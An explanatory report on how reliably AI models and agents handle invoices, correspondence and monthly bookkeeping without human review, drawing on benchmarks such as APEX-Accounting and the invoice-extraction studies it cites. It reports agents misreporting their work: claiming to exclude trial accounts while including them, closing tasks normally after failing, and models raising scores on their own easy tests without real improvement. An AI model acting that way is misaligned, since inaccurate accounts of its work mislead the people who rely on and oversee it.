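# How reliable is AI at business correspondence and paperwork without human review?

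## Drafting, acting and how errors are counted

Companies use language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text, to answer letters and emails, read invoices, keep books and arrange meetings. How far a company can rely on one without human review depends equally on how often the model makes errors and on what can stop an error before it has consequences.

A model is drafting when a person decides whether its text or entry takes effect, and acting unsupervised when its output takes effect (an email goes out, money moves, a record disappears) before any person has seen it. Suppose a supplier emails a small company an invoice for $1,250.00 and asks for half an hour next Tuesday to discuss prices, and the model misreads the total as $12,500.00. If the model is drafting, it prepares a ledger entry, a reply and a proposed time for a clerk to review. The clerk sees the error, fixes it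 in perhaps ten seconds and presses send. If the model is acting, the wrong amount goes into the payment run, the supplier receives a reply confirming it, and the meeting appears in two calendars before anyone at the company has looked at any of it.

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a mailbox or ledger, and left to take several steps by itself. Each operation it asks a tool to perform, such as sending a message or creating an event, is a tool call. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used a simulated office with ten tools to test whether agents act the same way when they repeat a task. One task, which takes three tool calls, is to find an email from a company called Acme, look up a contact and book an hour's meeting. Six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 19 tasks ten times each and got 77% of the runs right. The agents mostly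 called the same tools in the same order, but the details they filled in, such as search terms and the wording of messages, varied a good deal. Most of that variation was harmless. But the success rate was only 61% where the choice or order of tools changed between runs, compared with 90% where it stayed stable.

Unlike some tool calls, sending an email or making a payment is not easy to undo. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that restoring the agent to its state before the mistake would have been enough in only 35. Restoring an agent does not undo its changes to other systems, and the restored agent may issue the same payment again.

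### How much a person sees

Companies rarely choose between a clerk who reads everything and no clerk at all. Four levels of supervision cover most arrangements:

| Level of supervision | What a person sees | What takes effect unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Every item reviewed | Each reply, entry and payment, before it goes out | Nothing |
| Only flagged items reviewed | Items that the model or a rule marks as doubtful | Everything without a flag |
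| Samples reviewed afterwards | A share of the finished work, perhaps weeks later | Everything |
| None reviewed | Nothing, until somebody complains | Everything |

Strictly speaking, an AI is only drafting if a person reviews every item before it goes out. Reviewing samples afterwards lets a company estimate its error rate and may help it fix the cause, but the payments in the sample have already been made.

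Whether reviewing only flagged items is a sensible compromise depends on the flags. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four model families on six kinds of financial document work. Without confidence scores, reviewers could not tell which items to prioritize and had to check all of them. Requiring a cited source and a confidence score for each item cut the share needing review to 49%. The remaining errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations but exceeded it in the other three.

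Other results give less support for relying on the model's own confidence. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) measured how many fields in financial documents could skip review while keeping errors to at most 10% of the skipped fields, a lax standard for payments. With only signals from the model, such as agreement between its repeated answers, between 0.1% and 7.0% of fields could skip review. Adding evidence about the legibility of the text, the layout of the page and the consistency of the values raised that to between 39% and 71%.

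Software also misses some kinds of error entirely. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of case files in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. If software flags 60% of the errors it can detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brings 17 jurisdictions to the error target, and adding ordinary review raises that to 25. These figures depend on assumed rates, so they matter less than the mechanism. Even software that flagged every error it could detect would miss the other kinds, which are found only when someone opens a file that looked fine.

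### Measures of accuracy

The usual measure for paperwork is field accuracy, the share of data items, such as a date or a total, that the model reads correctly. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025), a benchmark of invoice reading, counts a field as correct only if it exactly matches the true value after some tidying of spaces and date formats. It counts a misplaced comma or decimal point as an error because that can change an order.

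The main weakness of field accuracy is that it weighs every field equally. A wrong letter in a street name counts as much as a total of 1,250.00 misread as 12,500.00, the example that Lonkar (2026) uses against average scores in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. Weighting the fields does not fix this, because Lonkar proves that under any weighted average one system can score higher than another overall and still do worse on the field that matters most. Lonkar instead proposes a separate limit on the error rate for amounts, account numbers and other critical fields, which a system must meet regardless of its average score.

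Document accuracy is the share of documents in which every required item is correct. It is closer to what an accounts department needs, since one wrong digit in an account number can send a payment to the wrong account. The touchless rate, which vendors of invoice software often quote, is the share of invoices processed from arrival to payment or rejection without human involvement. It does not measure how many were processed correctly.

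An agent's work comes in tasks, and the same agent may succeed at a task today and fail at it tomorrow. Pass@k is the share of tasks a model gets right at least once in k attempts; Pass^k is the share it gets right in all k. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced Pass^k and estimates both from n trials of a task, c of them successful:

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

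Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the benchmark averages the results over tasks. Suppose an agent books the supplier's meeting correctly in 15 of 20 trials, a success rate of 75%. Its Pass@2 is 95% and its Pass^2 is 55%, and the gap widens as k increases.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) found a wide gap between how many workflows agents complete at least once and how many they complete every time. They gave agents 507 business workflows, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, twenty times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of all attempts, completing 79.1% of the workflows at least once and 47.5% every time. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% at least once but only 13.4% every time, so the two measures rank these models in opposite orders.

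Pass@k, which requires at least one success in k attempts, suits drafting, where a person can look at several attempts and keep the good one. Pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, suits acting, because an agent that posts payments gets one attempt at each invoice and has to get it right again next month. Some bookkeeping tests therefore report Pass^8. A vendor's demonstration is closer to Pass@1 on an easy example. Of Ahuja's 72 configurations, 57 produced one fully correct run on one case, but only 32 met a production standard that included 99% accuracy over all cases and repeats.

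### Why multiplication is only a rough guide

Small error rates add up quickly over many fields or steps. If a model reads each field correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-field document has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of being fully correct. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finishing a twenty-step task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a forty-step task would succeed about 13% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) stresses that small gains in accuracy per step can also have large effects. Raising that accuracy from 95% to 99% increases the chance of finishing the twenty-step task to 82%.

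All of this assumes that the accuracy per step is constant, that steps fail independently and that the agent never repairs a mistake. None of these assumptions holds very well. If each of Claude Opus 5's attempts had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would complete about 0.03% of workflows twenty times in a row and practically every workflow at least once. Li and colleagues found that it completed 47.5% all twenty times and 79.1% at least once. The results differ from this prediction because failures were concentrated in particular workflows. The model completed 241 workflows every time, 106 never and 160 some of the time.

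*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula directly on chains of software tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single subtasks, which predicts a success rate of about 35% for chains of twenty, but the actual rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because a chain can succeed without passing every intermediate check that the single subtasks must pass. The rest seems to be real, because models that handle the early parts of a simulated environment tend to handle the later parts too. Failures clustered here too. In 169 failed runs across 19 models, the agents did the work correctly but then delivered a wrong or incomplete final answer, and 167 of those runs came from two environments.

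Errors can also cluster in invoices. If a model reads 1,000 invoices of ten fields each with 99% field accuracy, it gets 100 fields wrong. Scattered at random, those errors would affect about 96 invoices. If they occur five to an invoice, on bad scans from one supplier, they affect only 20. Document accuracy is then 98% instead of 90%, but the same supplier's invoices will probably fail again next month, and a second attempt by the same model may well repeat the error.

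Errors also cluster within a single run. An agent that picks the wrong customer record at the start will keep using it, and *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how the result can be internally consistent but fundamentally wrong. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the run's record contradicted the error before the end, which gave the agents a chance to recover, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because a model annotated the runs.

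### When a check pays for itself

Checking costs money too, and a company could reasonably decide to live with some errors. Review pays when

error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of a check

where the catch rate is the share of errors that a reviewer notices and corrects. Some illustrative numbers, which come from no study: 2% of items contain an error, reviewers catch 70% of the errors, and a check takes two minutes of a person who costs $40 an hour, or $1.33. If an error costs $200, reviewing an item is worth 0.02 × 0.70 × $200 = $2.80, and the check pays. If an error costs $50, review is worth $0.70 and the company loses money on every check. The break-even point is an error that costs $95.

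Lonkar derives an equivalent condition by comparing the expected loss from accepting an item without review with the cost of the check plus the loss from errors that survive it. This comparison shows that the short rule leaves out the errors reviewers sometimes introduce by "correcting" an entry that was right.

The catch rate is the least certain number in the rule because it depends on how carefully the reviewer checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI reviewer checked briefs containing nine figures each. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. An experiment on a model isn't direct evidence about clerks, but people are known to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias.

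Average losses can mislead as well. Suppose that 999 errors in 1,000 cost $50 each, and the remaining one sends $200,000 to a stranger's account. The average loss is then about $250, and at a 2% error rate review is worth $3.50 an item. Most of that value comes from catching the $200,000 error, which occurs once in 50,000 items. A company could audit several thousand items, never see that error, and conclude that checking was a waste. Lonkar calculates that to be 95% confident that critical errors occur less than once in 1,000 items, an auditor needs 2,995 independent items without a single error. Invoices from one supplier's template are not independent, so an audit that relies on them needs more.

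Lijo treats checking as a search with diminishing returns, which gives an error rate below which a company can stop checking. If it takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there, ten minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to sort out the consequences of missing it, checking takes more time than it saves once the error rate falls below 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Showing with 95% confidence that a model is that good requires auditing 352 drafts and finding no errors. Under these assumptions, until the model passes the threshold, a better model saves checking time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, because a worker who checks only as long as it saves time will check less and still let errors through at the same 0.85%.

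### Silent errors

A reviewer who checks only flagged items will miss silent errors, which raise no warning and leave the output looking complete. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports excluding trial accounts when its database query included them. The query runs and returns a number that gives the user no reason to suspect a mistake.

Agents usually fail this way. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models and found that in 67% of them the agent had changed at least one record, received no error message in its last tool response and closed the conversation normally. Only comparing the database with its correct final state revealed these failures. Agents also rarely report being stuck. Wan and colleagues gave their agents one tool for asking a question and another for reporting a blocked task, but the agents used either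 in only 7 of 219 failed runs. Every task in that set was solvable, so the agents had less reason to stop than they would often have in an office, but they still handed in answers when they were failing.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent errors in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. The errors went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the output eventually caught about 70% of them, while the automated tests mostly kept passing. In one case, an error page got into the source material for a daily digest, and the model wrote it up as an industry analysis of a "platform crisis" that had never happened. These incidents come from one system and were selected for being silent, so they don't show how common such errors are. They do suggest that without a human reader, the main way of finding these errors is lost.

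### The human baseline

These rates alone don't show whether a company should prefer the model, because clerks misread invoices too. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) notes that manual processing is prone to errors, which then spread through a company's systems. A model with a 2% error rate would be better than clerks with a 4% rate but worse than clerks with a 0.5% rate.

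A fair test compares AI with people doing the same work and audits both in the same way. Lijo proposes that the auditor examine finished work without knowing whether it involved AI, and that the comparison cover time as well as errors. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to fix. A typo in a reply to a supplier would take much less time than that to fix, but a payment to the wrong account may not.

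The answer key needs auditing too. During the study, Ahuja found that one answer in the key was wrong. Two models had been losing marks for correct answers, and a third had looked perfect because it gave the same wrong answer as the key.

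## Invoices read and paid by software

The supplier's invoice for $1,250.00 goes through six steps from capture to payment. Software captures it from an email, a portal or a scan, and extracts fields such as the invoice number, the total and the bank account. It matches the invoice against the purchase order, which records what the company agreed to buy, and the delivery record, which shows what arrived. It then codes the invoice by choosing a ledger account and a tax treatment. A person approves the invoice, or the software does by applying a rule, and the payment goes out.

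Errors can start before a model reads the invoice. In *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, the software that converted PDFs to text lost anything in the margins or inside images. The same invoice may also arrive twice, once by email and once by post. During extraction, a model can misread a character, choose the wrong value from several plausible ones (such as the net amount instead of the gross), or supply a value that isn't on the invoice.

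Matching and approval can fail even when every field is right. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example in which an agent handles a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. The agent finds a purchase order for the same amount with the status "approved" and treats the match as complete. But the purchase order also lists the procurement department's approval as pending, and the supplier's record has a flag for procurement review. The agent ignores the flag because its written instructions don't mention it. Those instructions are out of date, since company policy now requires procurement review above $25,000.

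Coding errors, such as booking laptops as travel expenses, are harder to notice. The supplier still gets the right amount and has no reason to complain, so the error may last until someone reconciles the accounts. Any error that remains when the invoice is paid becomes hard to undo. Levi (2026), in *How C3 AI’s Finance Team Automated Invoice Triage Inside Its SOX Controls*, calls accounts payable one of the riskiest places for an agent, because a model may reach different answers when it reads the same invoice twice and leave an auditor no record of why. The problem is real, though C3 AI sells software meant to solve it.

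### How well models read the fields

In September 2025, *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* compared two ways of giving an invoice to a model. Eight models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 families received either the image itself or a text version from Docling, an open-source document converter. The best field accuracy for each method was:

| Documents | From the image | From converted text |
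|---|---|---|
| 500 clean synthetic invoices | 96.5% | 85.5% |
| 350 scanned invoices | 92.7% | 64.0% |
| 1,000 scanned receipts | 87.5% | 47.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best image score on all three. GPT-5 Chat scored 96.0% on the clean invoices but only 69.2% on the scanned receipts. The datasets are public, so the models may have seen some of these documents in training. On the clean invoices, models did worst on the IBAN, the international bank account number that determines who gets the money. They confused zero with the letters O and U.

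Line items, the rows that give a quantity and price for each product, are also hard. *Invoice Information Extraction* (Yashwant, Paikray and colleagues, 2025) tested two systems on 102 invoices in October 2025. LlamaExtractor, which uses a language model to fill in a fixed form, got 94% of all fields right and 91% of those in line items. A system based on Docling got 63% and 58%. The sample is small and includes some invoices that the researchers rotated to make them harder to read.

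The electricity-invoice study, from April 2026, used 2,400 synthetic Spanish invoices in six layouts and two models that were already old, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-small. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the model's values that are right) with recall (the share of the invoice's values that the model finds). With instructions alone, Gemini scored 78.4% and Mistral 82.9%. With three worked examples from other layouts, they scored 97.6% and 96.1%. Changing technical settings such as output randomness moved Gemini's score by less than 0.6 points.

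Even with the examples, Mistral tended to fill in fields that were missing from the invoice. It found 99.9% of the values on the invoice, but 7.4% of the values it gave were wrong. Without human review, an invented value is worse than an empty field, because software can easily stop an invoice with a blank total but has no simple way to recognize a made-up one.

Other tests give much lower figures than these scores, which might suggest that models now get well over 90% of fields right. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, found that GPT-4o got 26.6% of 1,339 fields wrong on DocILE, a collection of real business invoices. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* reports that two later models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, got only 51.7% and 53.8% of fields right on 500 invoices from the same collection. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*,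 reports that Claude Sonnet 5 got 49.0% of 13,859 fields right on 800 receipts, which it read as text.

The studies chose different fields and marked them differently, so their results don't show that models are getting worse. *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, for example, ignores capitalization and punctuation in names and addresses but otherwise requires an exact match, so one extra word in an address makes the field wrong. When people checked some of Gurram's automatic marking, they found it too harsh. Published field accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of results at a company with different suppliers and a different definition of an error.

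### From fields to whole documents

On bank checks, a model's accuracy on whole documents can fall far below its accuracy on individual fields. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study from the insurer John Hancock, tested models in September 2026 on 750 synthetic checks with only four fields each: payee, amount, date and bank (one of three).

| System | F1, all fields | F1, dates | Checks fully right |
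|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.928 | 0.772 | 41.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with separate text recognition | 0.917 | 0.769 | 40.7% |
| GPT-4.1 from the image | 0.909 | 0.791 | 45.4% |
| Azure Content Understanding | 0.889 | 0.795 | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.468 | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on the task | 0.985 | 0.960 | 88.9% |

Most of the errors were in dates, followed by payees. The commercial models often returned every string on the check that looked like a date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right date 304 times and a wrong one 686 times. Better instructions and examples raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on dates only slightly, from about 79% to 81%.

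The F1 figures also overstate how often the models are right. Claude's recall on dates was 0.99, although it gave the right date on at most 304 of 750 checks, so the scoring seems to have counted a wrong date as a false answer but not also as a missed one. If so, and if GPT-5 rarely leaves a field blank, its F1 of 0.772 on dates means that about 63% of them are right, because 2p / (1 + p) = 0.772 gives p = 0.63. The same formula gives 77% for its payees and 94% for its amounts. Multiplying the three rates predicts that about 46% of checks are fully right, close to the actual 41.7%.

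Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, got 50.7% of the checks fully right before any extra training and 88.9% after training on 2,998 examples. But gains from this kind of training do not always carry over to other checks. A smaller Qwen model trained on the same examples scored 0.983 on the original test and 0.593 on 400 Indian-style checks. All its training checks came from 2024, and it gave the date 06/05/2024 for every Indian-style check. Because that is a valid date, a rule applied to each check separately would have accepted all 400 answers.

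Checks are much simpler than invoices, which have more fields, less uniform layouts and tables that can run over several pages. Patel and colleagues also tested models on insurance application forms with 36 fields. Two Qwen models trained on those forms got 92.7% of fields right, which leaves an average of 2.6 errors per form. GPT-4.1, without such training, got 76.8% right, with checkboxes accounting for most of the gap.

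The commercial models in that study date from 2025. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models on a different part of the job. Each model had to build an agent that reviews supplier invoices against contracts and company policy, flags anomalies and justifies its decisions. Each model did this three times, and its score on each of 60 test invoices was the lowest that its three agents received.

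The same model can do very well in one setup and very badly in another. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, 82% and 26% in three setups, and GPT-5.5 scored 81%, 11% and 0%. These scores measure both how reliably a model can build such an agent and how well the agent judges invoices, because a single build that doesn't work brings the whole score to zero.

Opus 5 got its 26% when asked to write its own tests and improve the agent against them. Such tests were often too easy and had a median of 7.5 examples. In one invoice build by the older Claude Opus 4.8, the score on the model's own test rose by 54.9 points while the score on the real test stayed the same. A company that lets a model grade its own invoice software could easily believe it had fixed a problem when it hadn't.

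### Checks that follow fixed rules

Companies can use ordinary software to check the data a model extracts from an invoice. The software applies fixed rules, so it always gives the same answer for the same data, but each rule catches only some errors.

Arithmetic checks test whether the line items add up to the net amount and whether net plus tax equals the gross. If the model reads $1,250.00 as $12,500.00 but gets the other amounts right, the check fails and processing stops. The checks miss errors in names, dates and account numbers, as well as wrong amounts that still add up. Yashwant and colleagues found that 93% of LlamaExtractor's results passed their consistency checks. But at 94% accuracy per field, only roughly 54% of invoices with ten fields would be fully right, so many wrong ones may have passed.

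*Perception, Layout, and Validation* also found that rules about format and arithmetic added little, because the models' errors were well-formed, so a wrong date, for example, was still a date. But its datasets contained no account numbers with a checksum, where such rules should help most. An IBAN contains two check digits, and a random misreading has only about a 1 in 97 chance of matching them. Checking them is a good way to catch a zero misread as the letter O, but it can't catch a fraudulent invoice that gives the fraudster's own account.

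Three-way matching compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. It would catch the $12,500.00 error even if the invoice's own sums agreed, because the order lists $1,250.00. It would also catch a bill for ten chairs when eight arrived, if the warehouse counted correctly. It can't check a bill that has no purchase order, as is common for electricity or legal fees, and it lets through differences within the company's tolerance. It usually doesn't check the bank account either. Because the match depends on line items, which models read less accurately than other fields, it will also stop some correct invoices, which takes staff time but doesn't send money to the wrong place.

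Duplicate detection looks for an earlier invoice with the same supplier, number, date and amount. A strict rule misses a second copy if the model misreads its invoice number, because the copy then looks new. A looser rule that ignores the number will stop legitimate invoices from a cleaner who charges the same amount every month.

Models can struggle with this judgement too. In *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, Teo describes tests at MIT of agents that resolve invoice errors. On 44 test invoices, the most expensive combination of models resolved 91% without human help, a budget combination 95% and a mid-priced one 100%. Every failure involved duplicates, where the agent had to weigh five competing rules, and the most capable model hedged on borderline cases. The best and worst combinations differed by only four invoices, so the ranking could easily change in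 a larger test. Even so, a company might reasonably prefer a fixed rule for clear duplicates and a person for borderline ones.

Payee verification compares the bank account on the invoice with the one on file for the supplier. Some banks also confirm whether an account belongs to the named payee. The check catches misread account numbers and forged invoices that list a new account. It misses wrong amounts paid to the right supplier, duplicate payments, and fraud in which someone has already changed the account on file. It also raises false alarms for suppliers with several accounts, which Teo lists among the obstacles to automatic processing.

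Together, these rules protect well against a gross error in the amount or account on an ordinary purchase. They help much less with invoices that have no order, and hardly at all with coding. None of them would have helped in the *TRACE* example, where the company needed to write the $25,000 limit into the payment software instead of leaving it to the agent's instructions.

### Sending doubtful items to a person

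A confidence threshold is meant to catch errors that fixed rules miss. The software gives each field a score, accepts fields that score above a cut-off and sends the rest to a clerk. This works only if incorrect fields tend to score lower than correct ones.

A model's confidence is a weak guide to whether it has read an invoice field correctly. Kumar tested GPT-4o on real invoices by comparing the confidence scores of randomly chosen right and wrong fields. The right field had the higher score 69% of the time when the model stated its own confidence, and 74% when the score was the agreement between five repeated answers. Guessing would achieve 50%. With an ordinary cut-off, both methods accepted almost everything. Repetition helps so little because a model often makes the same mistake each time. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, models sometimes gave wrong values with a stated confidence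 of 90% or more.

Evidence from outside the model's answer is a better guide to whether the answer is right. Kumar asked GPT-4o for each field of an invoice separately, and also asked it to list the values it could find. With the first method the model tends to invent values for missing fields, and with the second it tends to overlook inconspicuous ones, so disagreement between the two is a useful sign of error. Combining this check with the legibility and position of the text raised the measure to 93%, and 99.1% of the fields in the highest confidence band were right.

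That last figure comes from a test set of only 267 fields. As Lonkar points out, accuracy among accepted items means little without the share of items accepted, because a system can look excellent by accepting only the easiest ones. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, the best method, which also used a second model's reading, accepted 49.4% of fields on real invoices when the company tolerated errors in up to 10% of them. It accepted only 28.1% when the limit was 5%, which is still far too lax for account numbers.

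A cut-off can let through more errors than intended. The usual method is to check a sample of documents and choose the lowest cut-off that keeps errors among accepted fields below a limit, such as 10%. Gurram tested this on Claude Sonnet 5's readings of receipts, using 40 random splits of the documents. When the same sample was used both to build the confidence score and to set the cut-off, an average of 12.7% of accepted fields were wrong, and the error rate exceeded the limit in 95% of the splits.

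Using separate samples brought the average down to 9.6%, with 31.8% of fields accepted, but the rate still exceeded 10% in almost half of the divisions. One reason is that errors cluster within receipts, so a sample of fields contains only about half as much information as the same number of independent fields would. A stricter method that accounted for this clustering accepted 6.0% of fields.

When three people checked a sample of accepted fields by hand, they found only 1.3% wrong. The automatic marking had counted many acceptable answers as wrong, so the method was safer than the figures above suggest. But the company would also have paid clerks to review many fields that were fine.

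Confidence scores can also be too low. In *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence*, Vasudevan and Natarajan (2026) extracted three fields from 500 credit card statements. The average confidence was 0.78, and only 0.675 for due dates, yet auditors who checked 20 statements found almost no errors. A cut-off of 0.8 would probably have sent many correct values to review. The statements were easy to read because they all followed much the same template. The useful part of the system was its comparison of every extracted value with the company's own records, which flagged six discrepancies, all of them real.

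A confidence threshold also can't detect a problem with the invoice itself. A clearly printed forgery may get a higher confidence score than a blurry photo of a genuine invoice.

### Touchless rates and wrong payments

The share of invoices processed without a person can vary widely within one company. Teo reports that at one global enterprise, which handles more than $75 billion in supplier invoices a year, one regional division processes 97% of its invoices this way and another only 67%. These figures seem to describe the company's existing systems, not the agents in Teo's test. The gap comes from suppliers with accounts in several currencies, inconsistent tax treatment and credit notes that the systems can't handle, so the 97% division may just have easier invoices.

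Other published rates come from companies with an interest in them:

- Deloitte's *Hands off the task, eyes on the outcome* gives a rate of 92% for a consumer products company that uses its software, with a target of nearly 99%.
- Genpact's *Powering 65% touchless accounts payable with agentic AI* says that a client's rate rose from 7% to about 65%.
- Fit Foods, a maker of sports nutrition, told SAPinsider that it matches 85% of invoices automatically, which covers only one step of the process.

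Touchless rates don't count errors, so a division with a higher rate can make more of them. Suppose two divisions each handle 10,000 invoices. One processes 97% without a person and gets 1% of those wrong, making 97 errors. The other processes 67% without a person and gets 0.1% of those wrong, making about 7. A company can also raise its rate by lowering a confidence threshold or switching off a check. Deloitte's definition includes invoices that the software rejects, so a system that rejected every invoice would have a touchless rate of 100%.

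The meaning of "touchless" isn't always clear, either. Deloitte also says that people review and verify the agent's recommendations as part of its service. If they do so before payment, the 92% isn't evidence about unsupervised work. The analyst firm Forrester reports that many organizations already capture invoices without staff, but advises finance departments to care less about raw automation rates than about confidence thresholds, audit trails and the handling of exceptions.

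A company deciding whether to remove the clerk needs to know what share of payments go to the wrong account, for the wrong amount or twice. Deloitte says that its software reduces the risk of duplicate payments but gives no rate before or after. Genpact reports that its client's system identified about $381 million in duplicate invoices. Some of those duplicates might never have been paid under the old process, and the total leaves out any that the system missed.

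Comparisons with people have the same gap. The electricity-invoice study cites 2011 research to claim that manual data entry can be up to 2,958% more error-prone than automated alternatives. That research predates today's language models and concerns data entry in general, so it can't show whether a model or a clerk makes more wrong payments. A blind audit of the kind Lijo proposes could settle this if it compared a random sample of payments from each process with the original documents and the bank record.

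## Keeping a company's monthly books

When the company pays the supplier's invoice, it enters the payment in its ledger, the record of what the company earns, spends, owns and owes. At the end of each month an accountant closes the books, which means checking that the ledger is complete and correct, fixing what isn't, and producing the month's accounts.

The accountant first posts any missing transactions. They then reconcile the ledger by comparing its balances with other records, such as bank statements, and explaining every difference. They record accruals, which are costs from the month that haven't been billed yet, and update schedules that spread a cost over several months. Finally, they compare the results with the budget or earlier months and look into anything unusual.

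An early error carries into later months because each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. Suppose a company pays $12,000 in January for a year's insurance. The accountant should record the payment as an asset and move $1,000 of it to expenses each month. If an agent books the whole amount as an expense in January, that month's profit is $11,000 too low, and profit in each of the other eleven months is $1,000 too high. Comparing the ledger with the bank statement doesn't reveal the mistake, because the bank balance is correct all year. An agent that looks up how it booked the last premium will repeat the error at the next renewal.

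### One software company's accounts over a year

Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) describes AccountingBench, an early test of this problem that the research team Penrose Labs published in July 2025. Penrose gave language models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models had to close the books for each month in turn, and Penrose compared their balances with a certified accountant's.

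After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Later, every model's balances drifted by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. At that ratio, the balances would total about $3.3 million, and even a 1% error would be about $33,000.

Some of the errors were transactions recorded in the wrong category. In other cases, the models recorded transactions before working out what the source data meant, then had trouble correcting the entries. As the errors built up and the accounts no longer made sense, the models stopped trying to fix the accounts, which led to more errors.

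The test covered one company and used models that are now well over a year old, so the 15% figure is a poor guide to how a current model would do. The result still shows that a short trial can mislead. A company that tried an agent for a single month and found its balances within 1% could easily have decided that it was safe to use without review.

### A larger test with newer models

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models in July 2026 on 160 tasks from the monthly close. Mercor, which sells expert-made data for training AI, built the test with Ramp, a finance software company. Both have some commercial interest in showing where general models fall short.

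The test has ten simulated companies, each shown at month-end with its own ledger, spreadsheets, PDFs and accounting software. A team of 42 accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, wrote and solved the tasks. There are 61 reconciliations, 45 tasks on schedules and accruals, 28 comparisons with budgets or earlier periods, and 26 data entry tasks. The files contain deliberate traps and contradictions. An agent gets a short request like one an accountant would receive and has to find the seven or eight files it needs without a list.

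The agent finishes by sending a written answer, and another language model grades it against an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria. An answer solves the task only if it meets every criterion. Each model attempted every task eight times, for 11,520 runs. The score for criteria met uses three of those eight runs.

| Model | Criteria met | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
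| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.7% | 4.0% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 40.8% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 37.0% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4% | 2.6% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.4% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0% |

No model solved more than 2.6% of the tasks, or about four, in all eight attempts (a measure called Pass^8). Five of the nine models scored zero on this measure. The top models differed by only one or two tasks, too few to show which is the most consistent. For 93 of the tasks (58%), no model produced a full solution in any run.

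Partial success was much more common. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one model earned some credit on more than 95% of the tasks. Partial work is useful to an accountant who will finish it, but much less useful if it goes straight into the ledger, where a reconciliation missing half its findings looks the same as a complete one.

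Claude Fable 5 solved only 20.1% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. It would have solved about 55% if every attempt had an independent 9.5% chance of success. Repetition helped less than that because the model's failures clustered in particular tasks, as in the workflows that Li and colleagues tested.

Some models did much better when they could spend more per task. With a limit of $1 per task, Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria and scored zero on 38.8% of the tasks. With a limit of $50, it met 55.2%, at an average cost of $32.36 per run. Muse Spark 1.1 improved by only 4.7 points over the same range and came within four points of Claude Fable 5 at an average cost of $5.25. A company that limits spending could therefore get much worse results from the leading model than its published score.

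Changing the software around the model made little difference. Benchek and colleagues ran eight of the models in a second setup, based on Ramp's own, which blocked repeated tool calls and let the agent delegate parts of a task. The average score rose by 1.2 points, and most of the increase came from Grok 4.5. This setup left out the accounting skills and memory of Ramp's actual product, so a specialized product might do better.

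### Money released without permission and fees in the wrong account

The researchers also used a language model to classify the causes of 74 failures by the three best models. Reasoning errors accounted for 53, and none came from misusing a tool. In these failures, the agents usually found the right documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

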